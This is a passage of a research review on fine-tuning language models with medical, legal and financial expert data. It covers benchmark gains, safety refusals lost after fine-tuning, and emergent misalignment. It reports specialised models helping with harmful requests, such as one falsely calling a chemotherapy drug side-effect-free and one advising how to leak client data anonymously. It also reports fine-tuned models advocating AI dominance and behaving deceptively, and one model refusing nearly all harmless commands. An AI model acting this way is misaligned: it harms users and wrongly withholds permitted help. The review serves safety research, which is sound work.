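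More than half of the apparent damage was to the models' ability to answer in the required form, rather than to their medical knowledge. The scoring accepted only a clear match with the right option, so a model that rambled or listed several options got no credit. When the researchers instead made each model choose among the answer letters, the share of losses without examples in the prompt fell from 35% to 15%, and wins rose from 9% to 17%. Failing to answer in the required form is still a real fault in an assistant, but a developer can fix it more easily than lost knowledge.

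### How tuning one prompt creates a false gain

Jeong and colleagues chose prompts separately for each model because layout alone can change a model's score. On one test, Clinical Camel did best with a layout that put "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, while Llama 2 70B did best with one that used hash signs and a colon. The instructions and the wording of the questions were identical.

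Let m(p) be the medical model's accuracy with prompt p, and b(p) the base model's. A fair comparison takes each model at its best:

Fair gap = max m(p) − max b(p)

Suppose that researchers instead find the prompt p* that is best for the medical model and use it for both:

One-sided gap = m(p*) − b(p*)

The first term is the same in both formulas. In the one-sided formula, the second term can't be higher than the base model's best score and is usually lower, so the one-sided gap is never smaller than the fair one. This holds exactly on the questions used to choose the prompt and approximately on new ones. If two equally good models each score 60% with their own best prompt layout and 52% with the other's, the fair gap is zero, but tuning the prompt for only one of them makes that model look 8 points better.

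With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none of its 11 comparisons with the general model it came from and lost four. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won six and lost none. Counting even the smallest difference as a win or a loss distorts the results further. Together, these two practices raised the medical models' share of wins from 9% to 74% when the prompts contained no examples.

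Jeong and colleagues checked the original reports on nine medical model families, including two that also process images. Three of the reports contained no comparison with the base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

### Questions about hospital notes

The extended study added eight tests based on clinical notes, such as deciding whether a note shows that a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation stands for. It also added three versions of Med42, a model trained on medical exam questions, flashcards and general question-and-answer text. Only three of the eight tests left room in the prompt for worked examples. On those three, the ten medical models beat the general models they came from in 8 comparisons, tied in 5 and lost in 17.

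Without examples in the prompt, the results were more mixed. The first version of Med42 won six of the eight tests and Clinical Camel won seven, and neither lost any. But both came from Llama 2 70B, which was only pretrained and may not answer reliably without examples. Their training data included conversations, so they may have gained from becoming assistants rather than from learning medicine. With examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel lost two of three tests and won none, while Med42 still won two.

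### Losses on unfamiliar cases

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) looked for tests that the medical models were unlikely to have been trained on. They used 347 multiple-choice case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), along with tasks such as summarising notes and assigning billing codes. The developers who reported their medical models' training data listed papers, medical wikis, flashcards and exam questions.

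| General model | Medical model | NEJM cases, general and medical | JAMA cases, general and medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B | 64.3%, 30.0% | 57.1%, 17.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.6%, 74.1% | 65.0%, 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | BioMistral-7B | 46.4%, 37.2% | 52.1%, 27.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Clinical Camel-70B | 43.5%, 38.9% | 45.7%, 49.3% |
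| Llama 2 70B Chat | Med42-70B | 43.5%, 56.5% | 45.7%, 52.9% |

OpenBioLLM matched Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters but scored less than half as high at 8 billion. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed the larger model's parameters less, so that it forgot less.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of size. Dorfner and colleagues compared both OpenBioLLM models with Meta's Instruct models. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-70B was built from Llama 3 70B Instruct, but OpenBioLLM-8B was built from a Llama 3 8B that was only pretrained. The 34-point gap at 8 billion parameters therefore includes the effect of Meta's own post-training. In Jeong and colleagues' tests without examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B also did worse than its true base model on 7 of 13 and better on none. The medical training probably did harm, but less than the gap suggests.

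A similar mismatch helps explain the conflicting results for BioMistral. It did better than version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct, which its developers built it from, but worse than version 0.2, which Dorfner and colleagues used for comparison.

Med42 is a clear exception to the general pattern. It beat Llama 2 70B Chat by 13 points on the NEJM cases. Because Llama 2 70B Chat was already an assistant, learning to follow instructions is a less likely explanation for Med42's lead. Training on exam questions may have helped, since the cases use the same multiple-choice format.

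A correctly matched pair, Llama 3 70B Instruct and OpenBioLLM-70B, gave a more worrying result on LongHealth, a set of questions about long, fictional patient records. One part tests whether a model notices that a record doesn't contain the answer. Llama scored 91.7 on this part and OpenBioLLM scored 62.9, although the two were almost level on the case challenges. The model in the blood-test example lost the same ability, but the cause may be different here, since OpenBioLLM's training data is undisclosed. JSL-MedMNX, a medical version of Mistral, scored higher on this part than Mistral did, so medical training doesn't always have this effect.

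### Spotting rare diseases in discharge summaries

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping*, compared some of the same models on a task closer to hospital work. A dictionary program searched 200 discharge summaries for the names of rare diseases. It produced many false alarms, for example when a doctor had written that the patient did not have the disease, or when an abbreviation had a more common meaning. Each language model then decided which mentions were real, and the researchers checked its decisions against experts' annotations.

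Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for OpenBioLLM-8B, which Wu and colleagues describe as trained on medical instructions and preference data. Most of the difference came from precision (0.60 versus 0.44), so the medical model more often accepted a mention that didn't apply to the patient. Mistral scored 0.57 and BioMistral, trained on papers, scored 0.52. Adding examples to the prompt closed the gap between Mistral and BioMistral, but Llama 3 8B still led OpenBioLLM-8B by 0.75 to 0.67. Phi3-mini, a general model with less than half as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, did better than all the medical models with and without examples. Much of this task is careful reading, which training on more medical text may not improve.

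### Training on one specialty

If medical training works by adding knowledge, a model trained on cardiology should do best in cardiology. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, using exam questions sorted by specialty. They fine-tuned eight models on one of six specialties at a time and tested each version on all six. Seven of the models were general assistants or instruction-tuned models, and one was already a medical model.

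Training on the matching specialty seems to have helped a little. The best score in a specialty came from a model trained on a different specialty in about 70% of cases, compared with about 83% expected if the training specialty made no difference, since five of the six specialties don't match. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 69.9% in cardiology after training on neurology questions and 69.3% after training on cardiology questions. Individual differences like this are unreliable, because each specialty had only 74 to 102 different test questions.

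Yan and colleagues also found that training on any one of the six medical specialties raised the probability the model gave to terms from all six, whereas training on social science questions lowered it. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly shifted the model towards medicine in general and added few facts.

Whether this shift helped depended on the model. Training on a single specialty raised Llama 3.1's average score from 65.5% to between 69% and 73%, but lowered that of the older Llama 2 7B Chat from 37.7% to between 31% and 34%. Training on all six specialties together raised Llama 2's average to 39.4%, so training on exam questions didn't in itself cause the drop. A more likely cause is that the single-specialty sets were narrower or smaller.

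### Newer medical models

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, has a more favourable result. It tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and left out older medical models as outdated. Its weighted average win rate ranks each model against the others in the study, whereas a win in Jeong's study meant a significant improvement over the model's own base. The table shows results on tasks with answers that a program can check.

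| General model | Win rate | Medical model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Five of the six medical models did better than the general models they came from. The MedGemma results are the most convincing. The AntAngelMed result is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 0.487 for the general model and 0.489 for the medical one, which would be almost no gain.

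Besides being specialised, Baichuan-M2 differs from Qwen2.5 32B in that it reasons at length before answering. Elsewhere in the study, reasoning versions of general models usually scored higher than ordinary ones, so Baichuan-M2 might have gained as much from learning to reason about any subject. Qwen3 30B, a newer general reasoning model, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 on these tasks (0.559).

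Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on tasks with checkable answers, but higher on open-ended tasks judged by language models (0.568 versus 0.516). Baichuan-M2 also scored higher than Qwen3 30B on open-ended tasks (0.476 versus 0.413). Multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown either advantage.

Differences in method may account for part of the reversal since 2024. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models ignored formatting instructions more often than others, so they wrote a grading program that accepts a correct answer in several forms. Jeong's stricter scoring could count correct answers in the wrong format as losses. Warner and colleagues also chose one prompt per benchmark instead of one per model, which could favour either the medical or the general models, and they don't report significance tests for these pairs.

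Developers have also changed how they train medical models, though the study compares scores and doesn't separate the effects of different training methods. The Baichuan-M2 technical report it cites is subtitled "Scaling medical capability with large verifier system", which suggests training that rewards answers for passing checks. If the gains came from this training, they are evidence for feedback on a model's own answers, not for copying what doctors wrote. Warner and colleagues also provide eight of their benchmarks for this kind of training.

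### Papers and exams are not transcripts

None of the disclosed training data in Jeong's list consists of clinic messages or therapy sessions. The conversations used for Clinical Camel were between ChatGPT and its users, so a language model wrote the answers. The comparisons therefore can't show how often training on transcripts makes a model worse, but they support the earlier point that training on accurate text can damage a model.

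These comparisons could understate the harm of fine-tuning on expert transcripts, because hidden context is a much smaller problem in papers and exam questions, which have to make sense to strangers, than in a doctor's reply to a known patient. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect the loss of safety-net advice, since a model that never gives any can still pick the right letter. Separate safety tests are needed to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

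The comparisons could also understate the benefit of medical fine-tuning. General models have probably read most of the freely available medical text, whereas hospital records are private. Dorfner and colleagues argue that medical fine-tuning adds little knowledge, but they make an exception for such private data.

### Expert labels for narrow tasks

Fine-tuning has worked better when experts supply a label instead of a reply. In their extended study, Jeong and colleagues trained every model, medical and general, on the labelled examples for each test. All the models then did well on hospital notes, even though some training sets contained only about 450 notes. Earlier medical training made almost no difference there, with 68 ties in 75 comparisons. On exam questions, the medical models scored 1.6 points higher on average than the general models and never did significantly worse.

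The systematic review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* describes a study by Lehman and colleagues in which a small model, pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned for each task, did better than much larger general models, including GPT-3. In another project the review covers, two physicians labelled hospital notes by whether the patient was actively bleeding. The team trained a small model on these labels to help identify patients who should get treatment to prevent blood clots.

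A specialised model can also do well at extracting information. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reviewers preferred an 8-billion-parameter medical model for factual accuracy in 35% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 24%, and were neutral in most of the rest. The medical model's training had included question answering and summarisation as well as medical text. However, the researchers were testing their own model, and they compared it with GPT-4o rather than the general model it was built from.

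Specialised models have also done better than general ones outside medicine. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given extra training on a field's own text were better at predicting court judgments, finding claims in blog posts and recognising names in German novels.

These tasks are all narrow and have answers that somebody can check. A physician who labels a note for bleeding reads the same note the model will get, so the label doesn't depend on hidden context. The label also contains no bedside manner for the model to copy, and it can't be too short. Because the output is a single choice, it can't include a promise to order a test, which the model has no way to do.

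Labels can still contain shared errors, as the students' blood cell labels did, and training on them can damage a model's other skills. That damage matters little if a hospital uses the model only to flag notes, but a great deal if the model also answers patients.

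## Safety behaviour after training on professional data

Assistants usually learn in post-training to refuse to falsify a medical record and to urge a patient with a swelling neck to get medical care that day. Fine-tuning on ordinary professional data can weaken both behaviours, even if the data contains nothing harmful. It is less clear how often this has happened to released medical, legal and financial models, because most tests compared them with general models that had a different training history. Training on deliberately wrong advice can do broader damage, but such advice is very different from the mistakes in expert transcripts.

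### Refusals after training on harmless data

The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, in 11 categories such as fraud and malware, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst score.

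| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model was compared with itself before and after training, under the same system prompt, so the training caused the loss of safety. The loss varied by topic, and in every case the models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other requests. A clinic that tested its assistant only on medical requests could therefore miss much of the change.

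Other teams have found the same thing with narrower data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports more compliance with harmful requests after training on school arithmetic, sentiment labels or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) has the result closest to medicine. Standard fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to between 62% and 67%. Training on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, reduced it to between 60.5% and 65.5%, so the medical content seems to have made little difference.

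The size of such losses is hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up made safety scores vary surprisingly. Conclusions can also change with the choice of test requests and judge, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). The increases that Qi and colleagues measured are probably too large and consistent to be explained this way, but a change of a few points in a single run is weak evidence in either direction.

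### MedSafetyBench

Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *MedSafetyBench*, the first test of whether models refuse harmful requests specific to medicine. They defined safety by the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics and had two language models write 1,800 requests that violate them, such as one for ways a doctor could manipulate a patient's emotions to get them to agree to unnecessary surgery. Twenty-five doctors each checked 25 of the requests and judged that 91% violated at least one principle. GPT-4 wrote a short refusal for every request. Half of these pairs of requests and refusals were for testing models and half for training them.

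GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The six medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98 on harmful medical requests written by GPT-4, and between 1.78 and 3.78 on general harmful requests. All six were more compliant than Llama 2 Chat models of the same size. When asked to persuade someone to join a trial by hiding the risks of a chemotherapy drug, Meditron-7B replied that the drug was very safe and had no side effects.

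The medical models were trained from versions of Llama and Llama 2 that had never had safety training, whereas Llama 2 Chat had. They could have scored this badly even if medical training hadn't reduced their caution, so these gaps don't show that it did, although they are often interpreted that way. The poor scores are still a warning to anyone who wants to deploy such a model.

Han and colleagues then trained three of the medical models on 1,800 safety examples, half of them medical and half general. The table compares each model's original gap to Llama 2 Chat with the improvement after this training.

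| Medical model | Gap on general requests | Improvement | Gap on medical requests by GPT-4 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medalpaca-7B | 2.58 | 2.55 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| Medalpaca-13B | 2.36 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 1.86 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

The improvement almost exactly matched the gap, so a small set of examples made these models about as unwilling to help as Llama 2 Chat. The training and test requests came from the same process, which helped. But general examples alone also improved Medalpaca-7B's score on the medical requests by 1.05 points, so the model wasn't just recognising the format. Scores on four sets of medical exam questions held up. However, every medical example taught the models to refuse, and exams may not reveal whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions.

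### Newer tests in medicine, law and finance

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, extended the approach to law and finance, using the professional codes of American lawyers and of the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals. Their test has 2,635 harmful requests, and three experts in the field unanimously approved each one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the general models, while several specialised models, especially in law and finance, did worst.

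The legal models often failed by treating an unethical request as a client's question and replying with workarounds or litigation strategy. When asked how to leak client information to the press without being caught, DISC-LawLLM suggested ways to stay anonymous. The financial models varied more. When asked how to present only the profitable years in a performance report, FS-LLaMA offered to help, while FinGPT refused because doing so would be misleading. Hui and colleagues didn't compare each specialised model with the general model it came from, and some of the specialised models were far smaller than the general models in the test, so this study can't isolate the effect of specialised training either.

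In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models in the study, so each could be compared with its general counterpart. Seven of the 14 carried out fewer harmful commands than their counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

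This is the best evidence against the view that medical fine-tuning generally makes models less safe. The training could still have had large effects, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The UltraMedical models became safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. MedGemma was worse than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. Most of the 14 models were based on Llama, and the Llama family violated the principles in 81% of cases on average. A model that already carries out most harmful commands has few refusals that fine-tuning could remove. Robot commands also differ from the chats in which developers usually train models to refuse.

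### Training on doctors' replies to patients

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on a known set of clinicians' messages, which none of the tests above did. They used HealthCareMagic-100k, the collection of online consultations used to train ChatDoctor. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate all 100,000 replies for safety, and it rated only 28% as safe.

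The rating criteria behind the 72% figure were written for AI assistants and penalise prescribing for an individual or giving a firm diagnosis from a few symptoms, so the figure doesn't measure how often the doctors were wrong. In one exchange, a patient with pain and a swollen neck after a root canal asked whether to cancel a flight and a diving trip. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers, with doses. An assistant shouldn't issue such a prescription, whether or not a doctor should do so online, but the reassurance about the swelling would be a mistake from anyone. A transcript can be unsafe to copy because the expert made a mistake or because the expert had an authority that the model lacks, as with the copied sentence about a test that had been ordered.

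Shi and colleagues trained two assistants, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, on 50,000 unscreened replies. They then tested both on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 questions that patients might ask, from *MedRiskEval* (2025). It covers dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, acting as a licensed doctor, misinformation and discrimination. GPT-4 rated 38% of Llama's answers and 70% of Qwen's as safe. Clinicians who checked a sample of answers from related models agreed with GPT-4 89% of the time.

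The main comparisons leave out the untuned assistants, so they don't show how much the training reduced safety. They do show that training on the same replies can leave one model much less safe than another. It is unclear whether Qwen started out more cautious or kept more of its caution.

### Why safety behaviour weakens

The simplest explanation for the decline in safety is forgetting. Fine-tuning changes parameters that also support refusals, and nothing in the new training objective preserves them. This fits the declines after training on arithmetic, which is unrelated to safety, and the similar declines after training on MedQA and OpenOrca. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as forgetting and applies methods designed to let a model learn new tasks without losing old ones.

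A second possible cause is that transcripts contain almost no refusals, so SFT makes refusals less likely, as it did with "I can't see your results" in the blood-test example. This may matter most for the first few words, because a model trained to open every reply with a greeting and an answer starts to comply before any reason to refuse comes up. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since data that rewards only helpfulness can make a model less likely to refuse.

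Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, which suggests that missing refusals are not the whole explanation. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original model's 5.5%. They point out that reinforcement learning had shaped the original model's refusals, and example answers may not be able to replace that training.

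The third explanation is that professionals write for readers they assume are qualified and have a legitimate purpose. A lawyer writing a memo or a doctor writing to another doctor can therefore discuss a legal loophole or a dangerous dose without asking why the reader wants to know. A model trained on such text may treat every user as that kind of reader. The legal models that treated unethical requests as client questions fit this account. Han and colleagues also found higher harmfulness scores on requests with more medical jargon, but this was true of general models too, so specialised training can't be the only reason. A direct test would compare two copies of one model, one trained on content written for patients and the other on the same content written for colleagues, but none of these studies did that.

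### Advice written to be wrong

Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the first demonstrations, models trained on programming answers with security flaws advocated AI dominance and behaved deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer caused substantial misalignment on the general test questions, more than the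 insecure code did. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces the effect to particular training examples, notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment. Harmless data can, however, cause a model to lose its refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers to harmless requests.

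In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers in health, finance, law and code, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They measured the quality of the model's answers within the field and its misalignment on general questions. In health, finance and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the training answers were wrong. Wrong code caused almost no misalignment. Quality within the field improved sharply as the share of correct training answers rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off.

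The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts of bad data. Its results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers as insignificant, but its conclusion describes the drop at 10% as dramatic. The experiment can't show whether these wrong answers do harm, because the point plotted as 100% correct is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. If a model trained on 90% correct answers does worse than that, the cause could be the wrong answers or the fine-tuning itself. A run on only correct answers would have separated the two. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data, so the company has an interest in the paper's advice to curate data strictly.

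These experiments give little reason to fear that the ordinary error rate in expert transcripts will make a model malicious. Wrong answers made up most or all of the experiments' training data, and a language model had written them on request. Doctors' mistakes are scattered among correct replies, and most are sincere. A model might respond to signs that a writer knows their advice is harmful, and an honest mistake wouldn't contain those signs.

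The experiments don't show that ordinary errors are harmless, either. A model can learn a wrong dose or an outdated drug and still behave well on every other subject. The 75% threshold applies to misalignment in general conversation and would be unacceptable as a standard for medical accuracy. The experiments also didn't test errors that many experts make in good faith. The finding about subtle errors calls for some caution, because a reviewer is less likely to catch them.

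### Remedies and their cost

Mixing in safer examples has the best-documented effect. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of the HealthCareMagic replies to be more cautious, and five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these over three rounds. Shi and colleagues combined the reviewed replies with 20,000 others picked by a selection method to make a safety set, and trained on

Loss = ρ · (average loss on the safety set) + (1 − ρ) · (average loss on the unscreened replies)

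The weight ρ sets the share of training that comes from the safety set, but not the total amount of training, which stayed the same. Quality is the score on HealthBench, which grades answers in health conversations using physicians' criteria.

| ρ | Llama, safe answers | Llama, quality | Qwen, safe answers | Qwen, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 42.7% | 20.5 | 71.9% | 33.9 |
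| 0.5 | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 20.1 | 82.6% | 33.2 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Replacing all the unscreened replies nearly doubled Llama's share of safe answers and lowered quality by 0.1 points. Quality was 1.5 points below the best mixture for Llama and 1.2 points below it for Qwen, differences small enough that another run might change them. The models rarely refused, and most of their safe answers gave limited information with a warning or a referral, which is more useful to a patient than a refusal. But a generalist model had written most of the safer text, so the gain came largely from replacing the doctors' words with that model's.

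The selection method gives extra weight to replies that resemble the reviewed ones in their effect on training. In a separate test on 25,000 replies, a fifth of them known to be risky, the method raised Llama's share of safe answers from 57.3% to 69.3%. Dropping a fifth of the replies at random raised the share to 62.9%, even though it left the proportion of risky replies about the same. Almost half of the method's apparent benefit could therefore be noise or an effect of having less data.

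Training a model on refusals can reduce its general knowledge. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way, and the overall quality of its refusals improved by 28%. However, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by about 4 points. That loss may be acceptable for a crisis service but not for an assistant that also has to explain test results.

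Another approach is to keep the model close to its original state. The method in *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure associated with refusals during fine-tuning. It preserved far more refusals than standard training but did slightly worse on the new task. A penalty for departing from the original model, like the one that prevented most of the factual forgetting described earlier, is less effective against deliberately bad advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites tests of several such methods, none of which let a model learn the narrow behaviour while fully preventing its spread.

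Developers can also intervene after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction linked to refusals from the original assistant into the weights of the tuned one. Adding a reminder to the prompt takes less work. When Nakao and Takemoto told models to be responsible, violations among the 17 least safe models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The same reminder made the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refuse 96% of harmless commands, up from 7%, which would make it useless as an attendant.

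## Demonstrations, preferences and rubrics compared

An expert can help train a model by writing answers for it to copy, choosing between answers it has written, correcting its drafts, or writing criteria for a grader. Most of the models described so far were trained to copy answers, many of which experts had written for patients or colleagues. The other three methods rely on experts' judgment of answers, and experts often judge answers better than they write them. But doctors disagree about what a good answer is, and a model can learn to give answers that its judges rate highly but that don't help patients.

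### Judging an answer and writing one

A doctor who would have forgotten to mention leg weakness may still notice which of two replies mentions it. Suppose that a model's drafts are right with probability p, and that an expert shown one right and one wrong draft picks the right one with probability q. If the expert chooses between two independent drafts, the chosen one is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

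With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the chosen draft is right 74% of the time. An expert whose own answers are right only 60% of the time could therefore steer the model towards better answers than the expert writes. If q is 0.5, the expert's choice adds nothing. If q is 0.3, which could happen if most experts share a misconception, the chosen draft is right only 50% of the time.

The idea worked early on for general tasks. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. Raters also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Meta's Llama 2 Chat team found that the model's answers after SFT were often as good as those annotators wrote by hand, so it moved the annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

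OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios from 26 specialties and about 48,000 criteria for scoring the answers. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than answers written by physicians.

The gap also appeared on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor, where the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives their score as 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. By this measure, a copy of GPT-5.4 that learned to imitate the physicians perfectly would lose 4.4 points, even if none of its answers contained a mistake.

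A rubric rewards coverage, so a doctor who gives a short, correct answer can lose points for leaving out things the patient didn't need. OpenAI limits the advantage of long answers by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. OpenAI also built the test and ran its own models on it, though about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have counted against the models. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that searches medical literature, so the product's set-up may matter more than the difference between a plain model and a doctor.

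### Whether doctors can improve a draft

A model can outscore doctors and still benefit from their corrections, because a doctor editing its answer can keep whatever the model got right. The Decoder reports that doctors could improve the answers of the models available in September 2024.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and gave a model instructions for changing others. The drafts were generally accurate but contained occasional errors, and the doctors showed automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors.

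Much of the editing adapted general answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Such edits can teach a model things it couldn't have learned elsewhere. If a clinic has the same eye-drop rule for every patient, the model can learn it from a few corrections. But if the doctor changed the advice because of something in a patient's chart that the model can't see, the correction has the same flaw as the blood-test replies.

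In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafts of 24 reports. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their own usual work, and changed only about 8% of the text. They still saved no time, because they had to check everything. Burdick's guess that doctors benefit once they edit less than 30% of a message therefore looks optimistic, although reports take more checking than short messages and three physicians is a very small sample.

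Unedited text is also ambiguous as training data, because the doctor may have checked and approved a sentence or may have missed an error in it. If a clinic trains a model on accepted drafts as though doctors had written them, the model learns any errors the doctors missed.

### How well physicians agree

For part of HealthBench, two to five physicians each judged whether the same answer met the same criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, who agreed in 77.5% of cases and disagreed in 22.5%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

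Experts disagreed most about whether an answer sought enough context (30%), and more than average about emergency referrals (26%). A model trained on transcripts can lose both habits, and this disagreement may make experts' choices a noisy way to restore them.

Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Some of that pattern follows from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure an answer's quality. But it suggests that the labels used in preference training become less reliable as a model improves, because its two drafts become harder to tell apart.

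Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question multiplied the odds that graders disagreed by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Missing context is therefore a problem for graders as well as for models. But these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation, so better-written questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Language models can do much of the grading about as consistently as a physician. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on the same judgments. Its F1 score against the physicians' marks, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for other physicians. But on one part of HealthBench, Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported with its own grader. A developer can therefore compare two training methods only by using the same grader for both.

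### Where supervised fine-tuning was enough

The study by Savage and colleagues is the closest comparison of SFT and DPO on medical tasks. Both models it tested were already assistants. Each cell gives the score before training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 | Physicians' diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
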